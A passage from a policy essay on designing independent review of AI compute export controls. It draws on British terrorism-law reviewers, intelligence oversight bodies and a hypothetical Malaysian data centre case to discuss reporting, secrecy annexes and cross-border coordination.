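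Counting accepted recommendations would not measure influence well either. The Treasury adopted all 12 of Anderson's proposals on the procedures for freezing terrorists' assets, but these were mostly technical. He made other proposals, such as letting people arrested under the Terrorism Act apply for bail, fully expecting ministers to refuse. A compute reviewer could get every recommendation accepted by proposing only better forms and clearer guidance, and never questioning a threshold.

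In early 2012, officials gave Anderson access to the files after he told a committee in public that he could not do the job without them. At the time, the government was preparing a bill that it wanted Parliament to pass. A compute reviewer should be free to tell legislators about such an obstacle on the day it arises, without putting it in a report that a minister must first approve for release.

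### When a review protects a bad rule

A reviewer's approval can make a power harder to challenge. In 2011 a judge refused to allow a challenge to the British power to stop and question travellers at ports without suspicion, partly because Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that the power worked and that the country needed it. Anderson concludes that review can act as "a veil", shielding a power from other kinds of scrutiny.

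Anderson was less comfortable with the port powers than the judge had been. In two successive reports he recommended a full public consultation, and he drew attention to the police's claim that they could copy the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion or a warrant. The Home Secretary eventually agreed to consult, but only on six proposed changes that avoided the main questions. Few journalists or politicians took much interest.

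Then, in August 2013, police at Heathrow stopped David Miranda, whom they suspected of carrying secret files that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. Two parliamentary committees took up the subject, and legislators proposed new amendments. Both sides relied on his reports in several court cases of the period. His earlier work had not been enough to interest people in the power, but it gave them a reliable account of it once they were interested.

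The same could happen with the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Suppose a reviewer reads the Commerce Department's files and writes that the number "appears reasonable". Officials could quote that phrase for years, even if the reviewer had never seen the calculations behind the number. American courts have little power over export rules, so the quotation would be most harmful in Congress. The reviewer should therefore accompany every favourable conclusion with a list of the records checked, the questions left open and the date after which nobody should rely on the conclusion. Because the effect of this threshold changes quickly, that date should probably be less than two years away.

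### An open report with a closed annex

Some of the evidence has to stay secret, and American intelligence budgets offer a model for separating it from what can be published. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives a public total of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program's budget request and leaves the details to a classified annex. A compute report would need to disclose much more, because a single total would show a scheme's size but not whether it worked. A sensible rule would require the open report to include every conclusion, even when the supporting evidence must stay secret.

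Most of what legislators need to know about a compute rule does not identify a company:

| Subject | Open report | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Number of companies above the threshold, and the number the agency expected | Their names and chip counts |
| Errors | Share of sampled customer files that providers judged wrongly | The files, and which provider made each mistake |
| Cost | Typical hours a company spends on compliance, beside the agency's estimate | Each company's hours |
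| Use of the data | How many filings officials read, and how many affected a decision | The decisions and investigations |
| Basis of the threshold | Whether the reviewer saw supporting evidence, and how good it was | The evidence |

If the reviewer checked a random sample of 300 customer files and found mistakes in 12, the open report could give an error rate of 4%, with a likely range of about 2% to 7%. If exporters had filed 600 monthly reports and officials had read 40, legislators could reasonably ask why exporters had to file the other 560.

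The reviewer also has to compare each year's figures with the previous year's. If six operators have 310,000 chips between them one year and seven have 390,000 the next, competitors can guess that the newcomer has about 80,000. Publishing the range "250,000 to 500,000" in both years would prevent this. Before publication, each company could point out trade secrets in the passages that concern it, but it would have no right to object to a conclusion.

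The closed annex should come in two parts, because the people who need intelligence assessments do not necessarily need companies' secrets. Australia has begun to deal with this issue in the rules for its intelligence committee. The Parliamentary Library's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025) explains that the bill let the committee ask the Monitor for briefings. The bill also barred the committee from including classified material in its reports without permission, or anything that would "unreasonably disclose confidential commercial information". The word "unreasonably" leaves the committee some discretion, which companies might want a compute statute to narrow.

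Legislators need help to understand such an annex. In *Tabling Statement*, the Australian committee's account of its work on the bill, Ciccone (2025) recommended that the chair and deputy chair each be able to nominate a personal staff member for security clearance, because strict secrecy offences had limited how much their staff could help them. Without someone to discuss them with, a senator would probably read little of a hundred pages of usage logs.

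In the United States, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls, so they should receive the whole report on the November 2026 rule. The intelligence committees should receive the intelligence part of the annex, including any review of the classified benchmark. In Britain, the Commons science and technology committee could receive the open report and the company annex, if its members and staff had suitable clearance, and the Intelligence and Security Committee could receive the rest. The statute should name one committee in each chamber to hold a hearing within a set time, because otherwise each committee might assume that another was doing it.

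### Rules with no bill to amend

Anderson gave evidence while Parliament was working towards a bill that it could amend. The executive order of June 2026 was not based on such a bill, and Commerce issued the November rule under powers that Congress had granted years earlier. A committee that fully agreed with a critical report could therefore still have no bill to vote on.

Congress can demand answers from an agency through a bill that it has to pass anyway. The intelligence committees did this in directions accompanying an intelligence authorisation act, published on GovInfo, which gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to brief them on the Director's Initiatives Group. They wanted a list of everybody who had worked for the group since its creation and the source of the money for its staff. The executive branch had created the group, so the committees could not wait for a bill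 about it. Congress could likewise use an annual defence or intelligence act to make Commerce answer a reviewer's report. It should put the demand in the act itself, since directions in accompanying documents are generally not binding.

The reviewer could also send the open report to the agency as a public comment. The comment period for the November 2026 rule is still open, so Commerce would have the criticism before deciding on a final version. But a court probably would not make Commerce respond, because export rules are exempt from most of the usual rulemaking procedures. Congress can overturn a recent regulation with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and the procedure does not apply to executive orders.

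A compute statute could require a hearing whenever the president issues, changes or revokes an order on compute. The reviewer would send the committees a short note, and the senior official responsible for collecting the papers would have to testify within 45 days. White House advisers often refuse to testify, so the official should come from a department whose budget Congress controls. The official would have to defend the order in public, though the hearing would not change it.

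### Deadlines, reply duties and direct delivery

Fixed deadlines are easy to justify, given how ministers have acted without them. The limit should be set in calendar days. It should also be short, because Australia's experience suggests that ministers will usually take all the time allowed. Thirty days is enough for a long report. For a short report on a sudden change, 14 days would be better, since the reviewer may already have spent 90 days writing it.

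A duty to reply is harder to design. American law gives agencies 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is too long for rules that change several times a year. British governments aim to answer parliamentary committees within two months and can come close. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *First Special Report* (2026), for example, records a reply on 1 June to a report of 27 March.

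The statute could give the government 60 days to accept, reject or postpone each recommendation, with reasons. The government would have to say when it would act on any recommendation it accepted and when it would decide on any it postponed, and it could postpone each one only once. If the reviewer had attached a condition to a recommendation, as Blight did, the government could not count the recommendation as accepted unless it also accepted the condition.

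Requiring a public response might discourage some changes. Anderson found that governments sometimes do more privately than they admit in a bland reply. An official who would quietly fix a definition might resist if the department had to announce that the reviewer had been right. The reviewer could reduce this problem by raising small technical points privately and saving formal recommendations for matters that legislators should know about.

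Even a strict duty to respond needs somebody to enforce it, and a committee is better placed to do so than a court. The national security strategy committee was not satisfied with the reply of 1 June. On 23 June it wrote back with further questions and asked ministers, among other things, to confirm that they had no plan to review how they consulted people on national security. The UK Government (2026) answered in a letter dated 25 August. The second response took another two months, but the committee got it because it had the staff and standing to ask.

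Direct delivery would remove the minister's control over timing. The reviewer would send the full report to the minister and the cleared members of the lead committee on the same day, and the public version would follow within 30 days. A reviewer inside the GAO could use the GAO's existing practice of reporting directly to Congress. But ministers would lose the chance to prepare a response in private, and every extra copy of the annex would increase the risk of a leak. If a legislature found that too risky, it could copy a provision on auditors in the *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, 2023). If the minister fails to lay a special report before the House of Assembly, the Director of Audit sends it to the Speaker, who must present it.

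British reviewers already publish shorter documents directly to the public. The government introduced a bill on state-linked organisations on 9 June 2026, according to the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026). On 25 June the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation posted his *Note on National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), about how the bill would affect humanitarian agencies, on his own website. The bill has since become law, according to the law firm Wiggin's *National Security Act* (2026). If he had delivered a formal report on 25 June and a minister had held it for 30 days, it would not have come out until 25 July, by which time Parliament might already have voted.

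## Review of rules that cross borders

A reviewer's legal powers usually stop at the national border, but the November 2026 remote access rule applies to data centres anywhere. Suppose a cloud company based in Singapore runs a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, with 4,000 American chips of the H100 class. It rents 1,000 of them to a customer registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen, China. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold, so the rental needs an American licence. This would be true even if the cloud company had bought the chips indirectly. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers American chips inside foreign-made products and applies to later holders who took no part in the original sale.

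The chips also needed a licence to enter Malaysia. In the licence application, the operator said that only 300 of them would serve customers with Chinese parent companies, because it had mistaken the Shenzhen-owned customer for a Singaporean one. The evidence of this mistake is spread over several countries. None of them has a compute reviewer, so the last column of the table assumes that each of the first three has one who can read government files and demand records from companies in that country.

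| Record | Where it is | Government that receives it | Reviewer who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales; licence application giving the figure of 300 | United States | Commerce Department | American |
| Intelligence about the Shenzhen parent | United States | American agencies, and any partner they tell | American, with clearance |
| Import declarations; permits for chips leaving the country | Malaysia | Customs and the trade ministry | Malaysian |
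| The machines and their usage logs | Malaysia | None routinely | Malaysian, by visiting |
| Rental contract, bills and customer checks | Singapore | None routinely | Singaporean |
| Register of who controls the customer, closed to the public | Singapore | Company registry | Singaporean |
| The parent's accounts and instructions | China | Chinese authorities | None of the three |

The American reviewer would read the figure of 300 and have no reason to doubt it. The Malaysian reviewer would count 4,000 chips in the building, matching the customs record. The Singaporean reviewer could discover that a Shenzhen company controlled a customer with 1,000 chips, but this breaks no Singaporean compute rule. Each reviewer might therefore report that everything was in order, even though they could find the breach in an afternoon if they worked together.

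Governments are now investigating Megaspeed, a similarly structured Singapore cloud company with a Malaysian unit, SpeedMatrix. American authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls.

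The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister said his country was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken its laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

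The three governments are cooperating, but each is asking a different question, so remote access could easily go unexamined. Until November 2026, the US government held that export rules did not cover it, and customs officers cannot see it because nothing physical crosses the border. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Such an inventory could prove that every chip was still in its rack without revealing who had been using it.

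### Why reviewers cannot pool their files

Under originator control, whoever supplied a secret must agree before the recipient passes it on. Suppose American agencies had told Singapore that the Shenzhen company worked for the Chinese military. A Singaporean reviewer who found that report in a government file could not show it to a Malaysian colleague without American consent. If part of the report came from Australia, the Americans might need Australian consent too.

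In 2009 and 2010 British ministers fought in court to withhold seven paragraphs summarising American reports on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. The Foreign Secretary warned that publication would damage intelligence sharing, but the Court of Appeal ordered it, partly because an American judge had already described the same treatment in a public ruling. The case was part of the background to the American worries that Anderson investigated in 2012.

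A government can also use originator control against its own reviewer, by treating the reviewer as an outsider who needs permission from the foreign agency that supplied a secret. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government must not let this practice block oversight of its foreign intelligence service, and should make arrangements with its partners to prevent that. A compute statute could similarly count the reviewer as part of the government that received the secret. The reviewer could then read the secret but still could not share it with a reviewer abroad.

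Secrecy offences make sharing files risky for the person who shares them. The confidentiality rule for American export files has exceptions for Congress, its auditors and other federal agencies, but none would cover an engineer who emailed a licence file to a colleague in Kuala Lumpur.

Contracts and data laws can also restrict a reviewer's access to companies' records. The operator's contract probably promises the customer confidentiality, and its files may contain personal data such as directors' names, passport copies and login addresses. If the data centre were in Ireland, EU data protection law would generally not recognise an American official's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supported it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official permission. A reviewer is not a law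 enforcement agency, but a company in Shenzhen is unlikely to risk sharing data without that permission.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have avoided some of these obstacles by working through private contracts between American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written programme of customer checks, the provider would have had 10 days to supply it, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The provider would have had to drop any reseller that did not fix problems within 30 days. But a written programme describes how a company checks its customers without identifying them. The proposal would also not have covered the Johor operator, which owns its chips and does not resell an American company's service.

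Even where sharing is lawful, a reviewer may have no authority to spend public money on a joint project. Anderson could fly to Washington and ask questions, but he had no counterpart there with a duty to answer them. A compute statute could include a clause like this:

The reviewer may work with a reviewer in another country and share methods, published findings and statistics that identify nobody. It may share a company's record if the company and anyone else whose secrets are in the record agree, and a government secret if the government that supplied it agrees.

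### What intelligence overseers have managed

Intelligence agencies have shared secrets across borders for decades, so their overseers have had time to look for a way to oversee that sharing. The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council brings together overseers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including IPCO and the Australian and New Zealand Inspectors-General. Britain's independent reviewer, Australia's Monitor and the American privacy board are not on the published list of members.

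The council normally meets in person once a year. Its members compare methods and explore where they may cooperate on reviews and share the results, according to *Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC)*, a page from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies. At the London meeting in October 2025, IPCO and the Australian Inspector-General presented a case study on a matter that concerned both, including the law on sending information overseas. IPCO's technical panel led a discussion of AI. The council also gave tasks to six networks on subjects such as law, technology and inspections, and agreed to rotate its secretariat, which the American member had provided.

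The published outcomes do not include a joint review. After the 2019 meeting, IPCO wrote that members had chosen areas of work to better understand how they each operated. In 2025 they were still discussing how to make oversight more collaborative. Some of their sessions are classified, so they may do more than they publish, but legislators cannot rely on work they don't know about. A compute reviewer could learn inspection methods from a council like this. This council would not have helped much with the Johor files, since neither Malaysia nor Singapore is a member.

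From 2015, oversight bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland investigated how their countries' intelligence services exchanged data on suspected foreign terrorist fighters. Each body examined its own country's services under its own law. The bodies compared methods and legal questions but could not share secret information with each other.

In November 2018 the five overseers published a joint statement, *Strengthening Oversight of International Data Exchange between Intelligence and Security Services*. They warned that services were cooperating more and more closely while each overseer could see only its own country's part. They argued that if two services had exchanged information, their overseers should be able to discuss it too. Dutch overseers had met this problem with a database that the Dutch service hosted for about thirty European services. They could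 examine what the Dutch service did with the data, but not how foreign services had collected the data they contributed.

The group later adopted a charter and admitted IPCO, but it does not seem to have published any investigation based on pooled secret files. Its members asked for less secrecy between overseers, which only their governments and legislatures could grant. Still, five reviewers had studied the same subject at the same time and published a common conclusion without any change in the law, and doing the same for compute rules would be an achievement.

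### Europe's reliance on the American privacy board

One jurisdiction can rely on another's reviewer instead of sharing files. The European Union did this when it let companies send personal data to the United States. EU law generally allows such transfers if the European Commission decides that the other country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's first such decision for the United States in 2015 and its second in 2020. In the second case, *Schrems II*, the court held that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary. It also found that the official who handled Europeans' complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

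The Commission's third decision, in July 2023, relied on an executive order President Biden had signed the previous October. The order limited surveillance and led to a Data Protection Review Court, which sits inside the executive branch but can order agencies to correct violations. The order also gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board several jobs. The Attorney General had to consult the board when appointing the judges, and the order encouraged the board to review every year whether the complaints system was working. The Commission cited this oversight in its decision.

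Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision, but the EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, finding the review court independent enough. By then the White House had removed three members of the board, but the judges assessed the facts and law as they stood in July 2023, so the removals could not count against the decision. They added that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or change its decision if protection weakens. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025, and it does not seem to have ruled yet.

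The transfers are therefore still lawful, though the oversight behind them is much weaker. The European Commission relied on a board that had only one member left by April 2026. The Federal Trade Commission is the main enforcer of companies' privacy promises under the same arrangement, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. A European company that sends payroll data to Virginia is relying on an outdated description of American oversight.

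If Malaysia agreed to accept an American compute reviewer's findings, it could face the same problem within months. The agreement could require a fresh assessment within 60 days of the reviewer's post becoming vacant and let Malaysia start its own inspections in the meantime. This would be safer than ending the agreement automatically after a 90-day vacancy, because a president who disliked the agreement could then end it by not filling the post.

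### Four forms of coordination

Countries could coordinate their reviews in four main ways, which the table compares using the Johor example.

| Form | What it could reveal | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and statistics | How much computing power in Malaysia serves customers with Chinese parents | Agreement on units and ownership | Repeats the operator's mistakes about its customers |
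| Parallel reviews with joint public findings | How often operators misjudge who owns a customer | A reviewer in each country | Cannot name the customer |
| Mutual recognition of clearance | Intelligence about the Shenzhen parent | Security agreements and the originator's consent | Does not open company files |
| International body | Whether each country's checks work | A treaty or a standing agreement | Slow, and depends on what members allow |

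Statistics are the easiest place to start. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposed that the Commerce Department collect figures from American cloud companies every six months on how much computing power customers in each region were renting. The companies' billing records already contain the data they would need to report.

Those records would also help with the mismatch between American and European units. If the Johor customer rents its 1,000 chips for 90 days, it uses 2.16 million chip-hours. A reviewer who knows the chip type can then calculate that the chips total 15.8 million TPP under the American rule and that, at 40% utilisation, the rental contributes at most about 3.1 × 10^24 operations towards the European threshold.

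But the word "region" needs a definition. The Johor computing power could be counted under Malaysia, where it is located, Singapore, where the customer is registered, or China, where the customer's ultimate parent is based. Heim and Egan were surprised that Singapore accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023. Nvidia has since explained that its figures for Singapore reflect where customers are billed, and that it ships most of the products elsewhere. Ownership needs a definition too. Singapore's register generally lists people and companies with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, while the American rule expects data centres to look for any Chinese ownership. A Chinese investor with a 20% stake could therefore appear in statistics based on the American rule but not in those based on Singapore's register.

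Heim and Egan also wanted to catch customers who split their work between providers. A customer that rented 500 chips from one company in Malaysia and 400 from another in Indonesia would have about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, each below the threshold but 14.2 million together. They suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. The split might be lawful under the November 2026 rule if the two data centres were not linked, but reviewers could count these cases and publish the total.

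Parallel reviews would reveal more, because reviewers would test the records instead of adding them up. They could compare findings without showing each other their files. Suppose the American reviewer found that exporters had shipped 100,000 chips to Malaysia in a year, and the Malaysian reviewer found that 96,000 had arrived. The other 4,000 might be at sea or in China, and the two governments would know to look for them. In the Johor example every chip arrived, so the reviewers would also need to check ownership. If the Singaporean reviewer sampled 50 customers that operators had classed as Singaporean and found that six had Chinese parent companies, the American reviewer could report that licence applications probably understated Chinese use.

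Recognising each other's security clearances would be useful among close allies, which already do this for some joint work. For example, a British reviewer could read the American classified benchmark if the US government agreed. But clearance would not give a reviewer access to the most useful evidence in the Johor example, a contract and a share register. Recognition would also give the other country's vetting officers a say in who could serve as a reviewer.

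The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, may be a good model for an international reviewer. Its members, which include the United States, China, Singapore and Malaysia, assess each other's laws, including the customer checks that inspired the cloud proposals. Assessors from several countries visit, judge whether the rules work in practice as well as on paper, and publish a report. A treaty inspectorate, like the coalition body in the draft superintelligence treaty, may be less suitable because it would enforce rules rather than review them.

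The task force's record is mixed. Its 2016 report on the United States criticised the lack of information about who really owns American companies. More than four years later, Congress passed a law requiring ownership reports. Heim and Egan expected those reports to make cloud customer checks cheaper, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from them. Peer review can evidently help produce a law but may not be able to keep it in force. Compute rules also lack common standards like those the task force's assessors use, so a similar body would first have to write some.

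### Rival states and wary partners

China has little reason to help review a rule that restricts its own companies. It joined the task force because its banks benefit from access to the international financial system, whereas the November 2026 rule is meant to deny Chinese companies American chips. Any cross-border review will probably lack the parent company's records in Shenzhen.

Malaysia and Singapore are harder cases, because their cooperation matters more and they have reasons to be wary. The rule names both as places with a high risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under American export rules. A Malaysian reviewer who reported that 4% of imported chips were missing might bring those penalties on Malaysia. Malaysian officials would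 therefore have good reason to limit the reviewer's questions, or not to appoint a reviewer.

They may also suspect that the rule protects American business. A company with an American parent can send advanced chips to its data centre in Johor without this licence if somebody files the reports, while a Singaporean competitor next door has to apply for one and wait. The security argument is reasonable, since the US government can supervise American companies more easily, but the rule also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

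Heim and Egan expected a shared system of customer checks to work best with goodwill, though they accepted that the United States could sometimes threaten to withhold chips. They warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries and American cloud companies might transfer their foreign data centres to foreign owners. Commerce could build some goodwill by promising not to treat the error rates published in a joint review as evidence that a country tolerates evasion. Partners might not trust the promise, because a future Secretary could break it, but it would give their reviewers some protection when they argue for candour at home.

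An American reviewer could do a good deal without a partner, using Nvidia's sales records and whatever visits the export licences and local law allow. It could also check a sample of customers against public company registers. In the Johor example, this might reveal a Singaporean company with a parent in Hong Kong and no obvious need for 1,000 chips. That would not prove who controlled the company, but it would justify asking Singapore.

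The reviewer could also examine whether the rule treats foreign companies fairly. If Singaporean operators waited an average of 120 days for a licence to build in Malaysia, and Commerce eventually approved 95% of their applications, foreign governments would have a strong argument for a faster procedure. They could check those figures without joining any agreement or organisation.
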